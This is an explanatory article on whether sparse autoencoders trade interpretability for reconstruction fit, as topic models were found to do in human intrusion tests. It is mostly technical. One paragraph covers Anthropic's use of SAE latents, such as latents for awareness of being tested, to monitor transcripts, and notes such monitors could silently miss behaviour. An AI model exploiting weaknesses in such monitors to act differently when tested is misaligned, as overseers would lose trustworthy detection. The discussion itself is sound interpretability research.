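# Do sparse autoencoders repeat the topic-model tradeoff between fit and interpretability?

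## What are topic models and sparse autoencoders trained to do?

A topic model describes each document in a collection as a mixture of topics, where each topic is a probability distribution over words. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that takes a vector of numbers from inside another neural network and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. People use topic models to browse and summarise text collections too big to read, and SAEs to inspect language models. Both methods learn without labels, so nobody specifies in advance that there should be a topic about taxes or a unit for Arabic script. Training finds topics or units that fit the data, and people then examine them and try to say what each one stands for.

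Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) ran human tests in *Reading Tea Leaves* and found that topic models with better fit often had less understandable topics. Training and naming are also separate steps for SAEs, so SAEs with better fit could likewise have less understandable features.

### Latent Dirichlet allocation

*Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) introduced the topic model on which much later work builds, usually called LDA. The model is based on a deliberately unrealistic account of how documents are written. The process first draws a document's topic proportions, say 70 percent arts and 30 percent budgets, from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard probability distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. For each word position, it then picks a topic at random according to those proportions, and picks a word at random from that topic's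 distribution. Word order plays no part.

To fit the model, an algorithm starts with only the documents and searches for topics that would have made them probable. The analyst chooses the number of topics, K, beforehand; Chang and colleagues, for instance, tried 50, 100 and 150.

Blei and colleagues fitted a 100-topic model to 16,000 Associated Press articles and named some of the topics after looking at their most probable words. They called one topic Arts because its list began "new", "film", "show", "music", "movie", and another Budgets because its list began "million", "tax", "program", "budget", "billion". They then applied the model to an article outside the training data, about grants from the Hearst Foundation to Lincoln Center, the Juilliard School and other institutions. The model represented it mainly as a blend of Arts, Budgets, Children and Education. The demonstration is persuasive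 but slightly untidy, since the top fifteen words for Education include "teachers" and "elementary" but also "Manigat", "Namphy" and "Haiti", which belong to Haitian politics.

In a toy example, a topic model has two topics and a four-word vocabulary, and a document's topic mixture is 70 percent the first topic and 30 percent the second.

| Word | Arts topic | Budgets topic | Document's blend |
|---|---|---|---|
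| film | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 |
| music | 0.4 | 0 | 0.28 |
| tax | 0 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| million | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.19 |

The last entry is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.19, and the others work the same way. If the document reads "film music million", its probability is 0.35 × 0.28 × 0.19, or about 0.019. (The full model averages this over all possible proportions, weighted by the Dirichlet distribution, instead of assuming one set.)

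The usual measure of fit applies this calculation to documents that the training algorithm never saw. Blei and colleagues kept back a tenth of their articles for the purpose. The probability that a fitted model gives to such documents is its held-out likelihood. Since the probability of a long document is a vanishingly small number, researchers often report perplexity instead:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_d \log p(\mathbf{w}_d)}{\sum_d N_d}\right)$$

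Here $p(\mathbf{w}_d)$ is the probability of document $d$ and $N_d$ is its length in words. Lower perplexity is better. The three-word document above gives a perplexity of about 3.8, slightly better than the 4 that a model would get by treating all four words in the vocabulary as equally likely. Part of LDA's appeal was that it could assign probabilities to new documents. An earlier method, probabilistic latent semantic indexing, learned a separate set of proportions for every training document and had no natural way to do this.

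Only the last column of the table affects the probability of the document. A single topic with those four numbers as its word distribution would fit this document equally well, even though it would mix cinema with taxation. In a real collection, the same topics have to serve many documents with different proportions, which puts some indirect pressure on the algorithm to keep cinema and taxation apart. Chang and colleagues point out that held-out likelihood measures the probability of the observed words, not the representation inside the model. Blei and colleagues explain in a footnote that they call the hidden variables "topics" to exploit intuitions about text, and that they "make no epistemological claims" beyond the variables' use in representing distributions over words.

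### Why a language model's neurons are hard to read

Unlike topic models, SAEs are trained on the internal activations of a language model. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it turns every token into a long list of numbers called an activation vector. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, so the obvious way to understand the layer is to collect the texts on which each neuron is most active and look for what they share.

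The inputs that activate a neuron often have nothing obvious in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts and monosemantic if it responds to only one.

One proposed cause is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a network representing more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A direction is a particular pattern across many neurons. Superposition can work because most concepts are absent from most texts. For example, Korean text and HTTP requests seldom appear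 together, so their patterns can share a neuron and seldom interfere. If this is right, the network does have readable units, but they are directions rather than individual neurons.

In 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that ordinary, mostly fixable problems caused the polysemanticity in early test models, not superposition. He estimated from preliminary audits that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the claim in *I Can See Everything*, judged the work solid but overstated in some ways. If Cammarata's figure holds up, it weakens the case for needing SAEs, but it would not settle whether the units SAEs produce become easier or harder to interpret as their fit improves.

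### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

An SAE has two parts. The encoder reads an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes how active each unit, or latent, should be. The decoder adds up the latents' directions, each multiplied by its activity, to produce a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. In the basic form, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out for their benchmark of SAEs, the two parts are

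$$\mathbf{h} = \text{ReLU}(W_E\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_E), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_D\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_D$$

The matrices $W_E$ and $W_D$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}_E$ and $\mathbf{b}_D$ are what training adjusts. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which is how a latent comes to be switched off. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction of one latent, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

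$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{h}\|_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the latents' activities, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. A larger $\lambda$ penalizes activity more, so fewer latents switch on and the reconstruction gets worse.

In a small example, an activation has three dimensions (real ones have hundreds or thousands) and an SAE has four latents, whose directions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.8), (0, 0.8, −0.6) and (−1, 0, 0). The encoder uses these directions as its weights, with an offset of −0.1 for every latent, and the decoder's offset is zero. The input is (3.1, 1.26, 1.68).

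The first latent's activity is 3.1 − 0.1 = 3. The second latent's is 0.6 × 1.26 + 0.8 × 1.68 − 0.1 = 2. The other two come out negative, so ReLU sets them to zero. The decoder then computes 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 1.2, 1.6), which is close to the input. The squared error is 0.1² + 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.02. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 × (3 + 2) = 0.05, so the loss is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07.

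Both active latents in the example come out 0.1 lower than a perfect reconstruction needs. SAEs with this penalty tend to err in the same direction because the penalty grows with the size of each activity. Researchers would rather penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes in whole steps and so provides no useful gradient for training. They penalise the sum of the activities instead. Training can lower this sum without reducing the number of active latents, since halving every activity and doubling the length of every direction halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes two ways to prevent this: holding every direction at length one during training, or weighting each activity in the penalty by the length of its direction. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the most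 active latents.

### Size, sparsity and fit

An SAE's width is the number of latents in its dictionary. It corresponds to K in a topic model, and the researcher likewise chooses it before training, but the scale is very different. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons, and Karvonen and colleagues used widths of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000.

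L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, which is usually one token for a language model (*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). In the toy example, two of the four latents are active, so L0 for that input is 2. A lower L0 means a sparser code. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with L0 from 20 to 1,000 and note that earlier work found the most interpretable latents at an L0 between 20 and 200. Even at an L0 of 200, an SAE with 65,000 latents leaves more than 99 percent of them off on an average token.

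Researchers measure fit in two main ways. Explained variance puts the reconstruction error on a scale where 1 is perfect. Brzozowski and Chung define it as

$$1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation vector. An SAE that returned the average for every input would score 0. If the mean squared error is 0.02 and activations lie at a mean squared distance of 0.4 from their average, explained variance is 0.95. Definitions differ a little between papers. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* puts the variance of the error in the numerator instead of its mean square, so a reconstruction that is off by the same constant amount every time loses nothing.

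Loss recovered asks how well the language model still works when it has to run on the reconstruction. The experimenter replaces the real activations with the SAE's version, lets the model carry on, and records its loss at predicting the next token. With $H_{\text{orig}}$ for the intact model's loss, $H^*$ for the loss with the SAE's version in place, and $H_0$ for the loss when zeros replace the activations,

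$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0. Replacing a layer's activations with zeros raises the loss to 8.0, and replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 3.2. Loss recovered is then 4.8 / 5.0, or 0.96. Zeroing a layer does so much damage that a reconstruction can score close to 1 and still make predictions noticeably worse. Here, the remaining 0.2 of loss lowers the probability the model gives to the correct next token by about 18 percent on a geometric average. The two measures can also disagree, since a direction may account for little of the variance in the activations and still affect the prediction substantially.

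### What the objectives leave out

No term in either objective depends on whether a person can understand the units. LDA is trained to find topics that make the documents probable, and an SAE is trained to reconstruct activations accurately with little total latent activity. The sparsity penalty is the closest to an exception, because researchers added it partly in the hope of getting readable latents. If concepts really are sparse directions in superposition, a sparse decomposition has a chance of recovering them. But that is a hypothesis about how language models work, and sparsity alone doesn't guarantee readable latents. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent each time, and nobody would learn anything from it about the model's representations.

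Bricken and colleagues wanted a single metric to guide their work on SAEs, as test loss does in most machine learning. They tried one based on the total information in the autoencoder and its data, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed to them. SAEs with hundreds of active latents and low error could score better on it than much sparser ones. The researchers ended up judging their SAEs by several signs together, including reconstruction error and their own reading of the latents.

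As an SAE's fit improves, whether through a wider dictionary, a higher L0 or a better architecture, its latents might become easier for people to understand, become harder to understand, or stay about the same. The topic-model result is a reason to take seriously the possibility that they become harder to understand, especially because *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) derives the SAE loss from a kind of topic model under certain assumptions.

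SAEs began as part of a programme to break whole networks down into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much of that work, has since put nearer-term safety research first. Whether SAEs trade interpretability for fit still matters, because researchers there use latents for monitoring. *Circuits Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how they look for latents that are active in transcripts of worrying behaviour, such as latents for distress or for awareness of being tested, and then use them to monitor other transcripts. If better reconstruction made latents less interpretable, a monitor built on a well-fitting SAE could miss the behaviour its latents are labelled as detecting, and neither explained variance nor loss recovered would reveal the problem.

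## What did human tests on topic models find?

Before 2009, papers that introduced a new topic model usually reported its held-out likelihood and printed a few sample topics for readers to judge. There was little systematic evidence that people could make sense of the topics, though users of the models tended to assume that the topics meant something. Chang and colleagues tested this by giving people two tasks, one about the words in a topic and one about the topics in a document, and comparing the answers with held-out likelihood.

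### Word intrusion

In word intrusion, a person sees six words in random order and picks the one that does not belong. Five are a topic's most probable words. Experimenters draw the sixth, the intruder, at random from words that have low probability in that topic but high probability in another. This makes the intruder unlikely to fit the topic by chance and keeps people from spotting it merely because it is a rare word.

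Chang and colleagues explain the idea with two lists. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people quickly pick "apple", because the other five are animals. In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", the words share no theme, so people guess. How often people find the intruder therefore indicates how closely the other five words are related.

The score for a topic is its model precision, the share of people who pick the planted intruder:

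$$\text{MP}_k^m = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}\left(i_{k,s}^m = \omega_k^m\right)$$

Here $\omega_k^m$ is the intruder planted in topic $k$ of model $m$, $i_{k,s}^m$ is the word that person $s$ picks, and $S$ is the number of people. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the person picks the intruder and 0 otherwise. If seven of eight people find the intruder, model precision is 0.875. Random guessing among six words would give about 0.17.

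In a 50-topic LDA model of New York Times articles, the topic with the words "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting" scored high. The topic with "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" scored very low because seven of the eight people picked "taxis", one of the model's own top words, as the word that didn't belong. The other four words are about lawmaking, so one stray word can result in a low score for a topic that a reader might still find useful.

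### Topic intrusion

The topic intrusion task tests whether a model assigns sensible topics to a document. A person reads the document's title and first few sentences, then sees four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three are the topics to which the model assigns the largest proportions of that document. The experimenters pick the fourth at random from the topics with low proportions. The person has to say which topic does not belong.

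Some wrong answers are worse than others here, because the model may consider a topic central to the document or only marginal. The score, called topic log odds, takes this into account:

$$\text{TLO}_d^m = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(\log \hat\theta^m_{d,j_*} - \log \hat\theta^m_{d,j_s}\right)$$

In this formula, $\hat\theta^m_{d,j}$ is model $m$'s estimate of the proportion of topic $j$ in document $d$, $j_*$ is the planted intruder, and $j_s$ is the topic that person $s$ picks. A document gets the best possible score, 0, if everyone picks the intruder. In their conference slides, Chang and colleagues give an example in which the intruder has a proportion of 0.05. Someone who instead picks a topic with a proportion of 0.15 scores log(0.05/0.15), or −1.1, and someone who picks a topic with a proportion of 0.5 scores log(0.05/0.5), or −2.3. If six of eight people found the intruder and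 two picked the topic with a proportion of 0.5, the document's score would be about −0.58.

Wikipedia's article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored well under a 50-topic LDA model because its subject is narrow and unambiguous. The article "Book" covers history, science and commerce, and it scored badly because people disagreed with the model's assignment of these themes.

### Three models and two collections

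Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model that differ in what they assume about a document's topic proportions. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), LDA's predecessor, assumes nothing about them. LDA draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, which makes them nearly independent of one another. The correlated topic model uses a covariance matrix to learn which topics tend to occur together, such as genetics and disease. All three produce the same kind of output, so Chang and colleagues could use the same two tasks on all of them.

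"Reading Tea Leaves" fitted each of three topic models with 50, 100 and 150 topics to two collections, 8,447 New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007 and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, which makes 18 fitted models. It held out a fifth of the documents in each collection to measure likelihood. It also removed proper nouns, because in early trials people needed too much encyclopedic knowledge to do well.

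The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Eight workers did each job, which contained ten tasks and paid 7 to 15 cents. After answering, workers could see the "correct" choice, which the website presented as another user's answer. Small experiments suggested that this did not bias them.

### Better likelihood, worse topics

The table gives the average log likelihood per word on the held-out documents. Values closer to zero mean better fit.

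| Collection | K | LDA | Correlated topic model | pLSI | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 50 | −7.3214 | −7.3335 | −7.3384 | LDA |
| New York Times | 100 | −7.2761 | −7.2647 | −7.2834 | Correlated topic model |
| New York Times | 150 | −7.2477 | −7.2467 | −7.2382 | pLSI |
| Wikipedia | 50 | −7.5257 | −7.5332 | −7.5378 | LDA |
| Wikipedia | 100 | −7.4629 | −7.4385 | −7.4748 | Correlated topic model |
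| Wikipedia | 150 | −7.4266 | −7.3872 | −7.4355 | Correlated topic model |

The largest gap between the correlated topic model and LDA is on Wikipedia with 150 topics, where they score −7.387 and −7.427 respectively. These scores correspond to perplexities of about 1,615 and 1,680, so the correlated topic model's geometric mean probability per word is about 4 percent higher.

In the human tests, though, the correlated topic model generally did worst on both tasks. LDA had the highest model precision in most cases, and pLSI's precision fell as the number of topics grew. When Chang and colleagues plotted model precision against likelihood and fitted a line for each kind of model, the lines sloped downward. They concluded from this likelihood–coherence tradeoff that the models are "often trading improved likelihood for lower interpretability".

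The fitted models differed in how interpretable their topics were, but all scored far above chance. Their average model precision was roughly between 0.65 and 0.80, compared with 0.17 for guessing. Even models with relatively poor topics had many that people could understand, and Chang and colleagues took their results as support for using topics to explore document collections. Topics therefore remain worth reading despite the tradeoff, though it is a reason to choose a model carefully.

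### How strong is the evidence?

The downward-sloping lines are weaker evidence than they look, because each kind of model has only three points per collection, one for each number of topics. With three points, a correlation must exceed 0.997 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

K is also a confound. It is the only setting that changes along each line, and likelihood improves every time it goes up, for all three models on both collections. The lines therefore can't show whether precision drops because better fit makes topics less coherent or because people find narrow topics harder to recognise, whatever happens to the fit. Chang and colleagues suggest that topics become less useful to people as they become more fine-grained. Separating the two explanations would require comparing models with the same K but different likelihoods, for instance because one had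 trained on more data. In their slides, Chang and colleagues listed the shape of the likelihood–interpretability curve, and the effect of training methods and settings, as future work.

Comparing different models at the same K avoids this confound, but it leaves fewer conflicts between fit and coherence than the summary of the result suggests. The correlated topic model has the best likelihood in only three of the six rows, though it is best in five of six on the other measure of fit, the average rank a model gives to the words that actually occur in a document. With 50 topics, LDA has the best likelihood on both collections, so if people also prefer LDA's topics there, the same model wins on both fit and coherence. On the New York Times with 150 topics, the correlated topic model's likelihood beats LDA's by only 0.001. The clearest conflicts are in the Wikipedia comparisons with 100 and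 150 topics, and there is a smaller one in the New York Times comparison with 100.

pLSI complicates the picture in a different way. Chang and colleagues suggest that its topics may get worse with larger K because of overfitting, which means learning accidents of the training documents that do not carry over to new ones. Overfitting normally shows up as poor held-out likelihood. Yet pLSI's held-out likelihood keeps improving up to 150 topics, and on the New York Times it ends up the best of the three.

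Part of the reason may be how they calculated likelihood. To score a held-out document, they estimated its topic proportions from the document itself, then computed the probability of the same words given those proportions. The topics come only from training documents, but 150 topics can be mixed in more ways than 50 to match a test document. Some of the improvement from adding topics could come from this flexibility rather than from better prediction.

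### Could the tasks be unfair to some models?

The word-intrusion questions may have been harder for the correlated topic model's topics. Each intruder comes from another topic in the same model, and Chang and colleagues point out that this other topic could be closely related to the one being tested. If the intruder in a music topic comes from a topic about concerts, people may miss it even though the music topic is coherent.

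The intruder test can underrate a coherent topic. *Machine Reading Tea Leaves* (Lau, Newman and Baldwin, 2014) reused the topics and answers from the 2009 study and had new Mechanical Turk workers rate the topics directly on a three-point scale, without intruders. On a scale from 0 to 1, workers rated the coherence of a topic about population statistics, with words such as "census", "ethnic" and "female", at 0.92. Its model precision, the share of workers who found the intruder "village", was only 0.25. The test can also overrate an incoherent topic. Everyone found the intruder in "choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist", but workers who rated the topic directly gave it 0.14.

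These mistakes seem to matter much less when scores are averaged over a whole model. Lau and colleagues compared average ratings with average model precision across the nine models fitted to each collection, and found correlations of 0.90 for Wikipedia and 0.92 for the New York Times. For individual topics, the correlations were only 0.67 and 0.64. The ratings did not involve intruders, so awkward intruders are unlikely to explain most of the differences between models. They could still explain some of the correlated topic model's deficit, because the correlation across nine models can be high even if one type of model has slightly too low a precision score.

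*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar in meaning each intruder was to the topic's top words. People did slightly worse when the similarity was higher (a correlation of −0.145). Correcting for this did not change the ranking of the six kinds of model tested, which did not include the correlated topic model.

Topic log odds has a different weakness, since it depends on the model's own proportions as well as on people's choices. If someone mistakenly picks a topic with a proportion of 0.5, a model that gives the intruder a proportion of 0.05 loses 2.3 points, while a model that gives it 0.0005 loses 6.9 points for the same mistake. With the settings that Chang and colleagues used, LDA can't give any topic a proportion below about 0.002 in a 300-word article with 150 topics. The correlated topic model has no such minimum, so its poor topic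 log odds could come partly from smaller proportions and not from more disagreement with people.

Topic log odds (the score for the topic-intrusion test) also stay nearly constant for LDA and pLSI as the number of topics, K, grows from 50 to 150, even though likelihood improves throughout. The results for these two models show that better likelihood did not help people, but not that it hurt them. Topic log odds decline only for the correlated topic model.

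Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) judged that the 2009 study had too few participants. They calculated in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* that a study needs at least fifteen people per topic to have a 90 percent chance of detecting realistic differences between models. Chang and colleagues also report no significance tests for the differences between their models. The correlated topic model does badly often enough that chance alone seems unlikely to explain it, but the size of its disadvantage is uncertain.

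### Scoring coherence automatically

Human tests are slow and expensive, so researchers soon looked for a formula to replace them. In *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010) fitted LDA to 55,000 news articles and 12,000 books and asked people to rate the topics from 1 to 3. Every rater gave the top mark to a topic beginning "space earth moon science scientist" and the bottom mark to one beginning "king bond berry bill ray". The team then tried to predict the ratings with measures based on a dictionary-like database, Wikipedia and Google searches.

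One of the best was also one of the simplest. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words appear close together than they would if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(w_i, w_j) = \log\frac{p(w_i, w_j)}{p(w_i)\,p(w_j)}$$

Newman and colleagues slid a ten-word window across all of English Wikipedia to estimate these probabilities. They took the ten most probable words of a topic, calculated PMI for each of the 45 pairs, and used the median as the topic's score. On the news topics, the scores' rank correlation with human ratings was 0.78, almost the same as the 0.79 agreement among the raters.

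Suppose two words each appear in 1 percent of windows and appear together in 0.5 percent. Unrelated words would appear together in only 0.01 percent, so PMI is log(50), or about 3.9. Plain PMI tends to be higher for rare words, so Lau and colleagues divided it by −log p(w_i, w_j). The result, normalised PMI (NPMI), has a maximum of 1 and is 0 for unrelated words. In this example it is 3.9/5.3, or 0.74.

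In *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models*, Mimno, Wallach and colleagues (2011) proposed a related score based on how probable one top word is given another. It needs no outside text because it uses word counts from the topic model's own training collection. They also changed LDA's training procedure to take these word pairings into account. According to Lau and colleagues, this variant produced topics that scored higher than LDA's on the same measure. That is less convincing than people judging the topics more coherent.

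Automatic scores work better for comparing whole models than for judging individual topics. For the 2009 models, Lau and colleagues found that a model's average NPMI correlated with its average human rating at 0.90 on Wikipedia and 0.98 on the New York Times. For single topics, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.74. NPMI still predicted human ratings of single topics about as well as one person's rating predicted everyone else's, so it became the usual way to compare topic models.

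### When fit and automatic coherence come apart

Once coherence was easy to score, developers could report it alongside perplexity, and a gain in one did not always mean a loss in the other. In 2017 Akash Srivastava and Charles Sutton introduced ProdLDA, a neural-network version of LDA that combines a document's topics by multiplying their word preferences instead of averaging their word distributions. They reported that its topics were more coherent than LDA's but that its perplexity was worse, which is consistent with a tradeoff between fit and coherence.

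Adji Dieng, Francisco Ruiz and David Blei introduced the embedded topic model in 2020, and their results go against the tradeoff between fit and interpretability. The model represents words and topics as vectors in the same space, so words with similar meanings tend to have similar probabilities in a topic. The researchers reported better prediction than LDA and better topic quality, which they defined as automatic coherence multiplied by a measure of how little the topics overlap. If both results hold, a change that adds useful information about language can improve both fit and coherence.

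Hoyle and colleagues reviewed forty papers on neural topic models, all of which claimed better coherence than earlier models. Developers based these claims on automatic scores that had been validated on older models, and it was unclear whether the scores would work on neural ones. None of the forty papers included a systematic human evaluation.

Hoyle and colleagues then ran a human test comparing LDA with the embedded topic model and D-VAE, a neural model that improves on ProdLDA. Each model had 50 topics and was trained on Wikipedia and New York Times text. For each model, they ran an equally large search and chose the settings with the highest NPMI. At least fifteen people judged each sampled topic, through word intrusion or a three-point rating.

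D-VAE clearly scored highest on NPMI, followed by LDA and then the embedded topic model. On Wikipedia, average NPMI over the top five words was 0.256 for D-VAE and 0.156 for LDA. Human judgements put the models much closer together, with D-VAE doing better on word intrusion and LDA doing better on ratings. The embedded topic model was significantly worse than D-VAE at word intrusion on Wikipedia. Its reported coherence advantage over LDA did not reappear with different data and settings, so it is weaker evidence that fit and coherence can improve together.

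To see how often automatic scores mislead, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics from their pool and treated them as the output of two models. Between 19 and 48 percent of the significant differences in automatic score had no matching difference in human judgement, depending on the data and the score. For NPMI, the figure was at least 31 percent. Correlations between automatic scores and human answers for individual topics ranged from 0.17 to 0.48.

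One cause is unfamiliar vocabulary. People said they knew the words in more than 90 percent of cases for LDA and the embedded topic model, but only 70 percent for D-VAE. One D-VAE topic consisted of abbreviations from company earnings reports, such as "6mo", "otc" and "qtr". These often appear together in the New York Times, so the topic had a high NPMI of 0.56, but people rated it only 1.6 out of 3 on average.

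The human tests have a similar problem, because coherence depends on the reader as well as on the topic. An LDA topic with "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "broker" and "kitchen" comes from property listings. Only 23 percent of people found its intruder, though someone who knew the newspaper might have recognised the theme at once. The general public may therefore be the wrong judges of topics from a specialist's collection.

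### Tests with specialist readers

Prouteau and colleagues fitted six kinds of model to 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. Five philosophy students, who knew the subject, did the word-intrusion task, this time with four top words and one intruder. The automatic score was C_v, which is related to NPMI and compares words by the other words they appear with.

The mismatch was larger than in the earlier studies. Top2Vec, a model that finds topics by clustering document vectors, had the highest C_v, between 0.72 and 0.80, but the students found 69 percent of its intruders, the lowest share of the six models. BERTopic, another clustering model, had the second-lowest C_v but the highest share of intruders found, 90 percent. The confidence intervals are wide, so the order of the models in between is uncertain.

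This study also gives some evidence on whether topics become harder to understand as K grows. For most of the models, the students did better when there were fewer topics. With BERTopic, for example, they found every intruder when there were 10 topics and 82 percent when there were 54. With LDA, however, they did better with about 50 topics than with 10. Prouteau and colleagues judged that they had too few answers to draw a firm conclusion. The pattern is compatible with the 2009 result but doesn't settle the question, especially since the 2009 study began at 50 topics, about where this one stopped.

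None of these later studies repeated the original comparison of held-out likelihood with human judgement on a new set of models. Lau and colleagues confirmed the 2009 human judgements with new ratings, but they used the same topics. Hoyle and colleagues and Prouteau and colleagues compared human judgement with automatic coherence scores rather than likelihood. Much of the later literature still treats the tradeoff as established, but descriptions of the finding vary. Newman and colleagues wrote that people preferred models with worse perplexity "in some cases". *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) describes a low correlation between perplexity and human judgement, while Lau and colleagues describe a negative one.

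### A weak lesson and a strong one

A low correlation between fit and coherence supports a weaker conclusion than a negative correlation does. The weaker conclusion is that better held-out likelihood does not guarantee more coherent topics, and people may even find the topics less coherent. The 2009 study supports this well, since one convincing counterexample is enough and the correlated topic model on Wikipedia provides two, at 100 and 150 topics. The result is also to be expected, because likelihood does not measure how a model divides words into topics.

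In its strong form, the tradeoff means that improving either fit or coherence tends to damage the other. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. It comes mainly from increasing the number of topics, K, where the narrowness of the topics could be the real cause, and from one kind of model whose scores may be somewhat too low. Topic log odds for LDA and pLSI do not support this tradeoff. Results for ProdLDA support it and those for the embedded topic model do not, but both results depend on automatic scores that often differ from human judgments.

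For SAEs, the weak form implies that explained variance or loss recovered cannot replace a direct test of whether people understand the latents, such as the intrusion tests researchers have since adapted for SAEs. The weak form would be wrong if better-fitting SAEs reliably had more interpretable latents. The strong form makes the riskier prediction that interpretability falls as fit improves. The 2009 study could not separate fit from the number of topics, so a fair test has to look separately at improvements in fit that come from greater width, from more active latents, and from a better architecture at the same width and L0. If interpretability fell only when width increased, narrower latents would explain the drop better than fit would.

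## How closely does training a sparse autoencoder match fitting a topic model?

The 2009 study measured fit by held-out likelihood, which is a probability, while SAE researchers mostly use reconstruction error, which is a squared distance. The two measures are closely related, so the topic-model result could carry over to SAEs. Girrbach and Akata derive the whole SAE loss, including the sparsity penalty, from a topic model for vectors. Their derivation has a gap, but the relationship between the two measures does not depend on it.

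### Squared error as a likelihood

Suppose that an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $d$ numbers equals its reconstruction plus Gaussian noise, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every dimension. Its negative log-likelihood is then

$$-\log p(\mathbf{x} \mid \hat{\mathbf{x}}) = \frac{\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

The last term does not depend on the reconstruction, so for a given noise variance, the SAE with the lowest squared error also makes the activations most probable. The toy SAE with four latents had a squared error of 0.02. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.01, the first term is 1. An SAE with twice the error would have a first term of 2 and would give the activation 37 percent as much probability density.

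Topic models are fitted in the same way, but with a different kind of noise. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a table of word counts as the product of two smaller tables, one of topics and one of topic amounts. *A Double Parametric Bootstrap Test for Topic Models* (2017) explains that minimising the generalised Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common error measure for this problem, is the same as maximising the likelihood of the counts under a Poisson distribution. According to *On the Connection Between Non-negative Matrix Factorization and Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2024), the factorisation becomes LDA if the columns of both tables have to sum to one and the topic proportions have a Dirichlet prior.

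The match is especially close for the likelihoods in the 2009 study, which used topic proportions estimated from the held-out documents themselves. An SAE's encoder likewise takes the activation as input before the decoder reconstructs it, so its score can also improve simply because the model is more flexible.

### A topic model for vectors

Girrbach and Akata's continuous topic model describes how an embedding, a vector that represents a whole text or image, could arise:

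1. Draw topic proportions $\theta$ from a Dirichlet distribution, as in LDA.
2. Draw a number of contributions from a Poisson distribution with mean $\rho$.
3. For each contribution, pick a topic $k$ according to $\theta$. Draw a direction from a Gaussian centred on the topic's mean direction $\mu_k$, draw a strength from a Gamma distribution (a flexible distribution over positive numbers), and multiply the two.
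4. Add up all the contributions, plus Gaussian noise.

Contributions correspond to the words of a document. LDA draws a word from the chosen topic, while this model draws a vector of some length. The average embedding is a weighted sum of topic directions, just as LDA's expected word frequencies are a weighted sum of the topics' word distributions.

Three assumptions lead from this model to the SAE loss. One is that an embedding has a very large number of contributions that are very small on average. Formally, $\rho$ goes to infinity while the shape parameter of the Gamma distribution, $\alpha_0$, goes to zero, and their product approaches a constant $\kappa$. The total strength of topic $k$ and the total over all topics then follow

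$$S_k \sim \text{Gamma}(\kappa\theta_k, \beta), \qquad s = \sum_k S_k \sim \text{Gamma}(\kappa, \beta)$$

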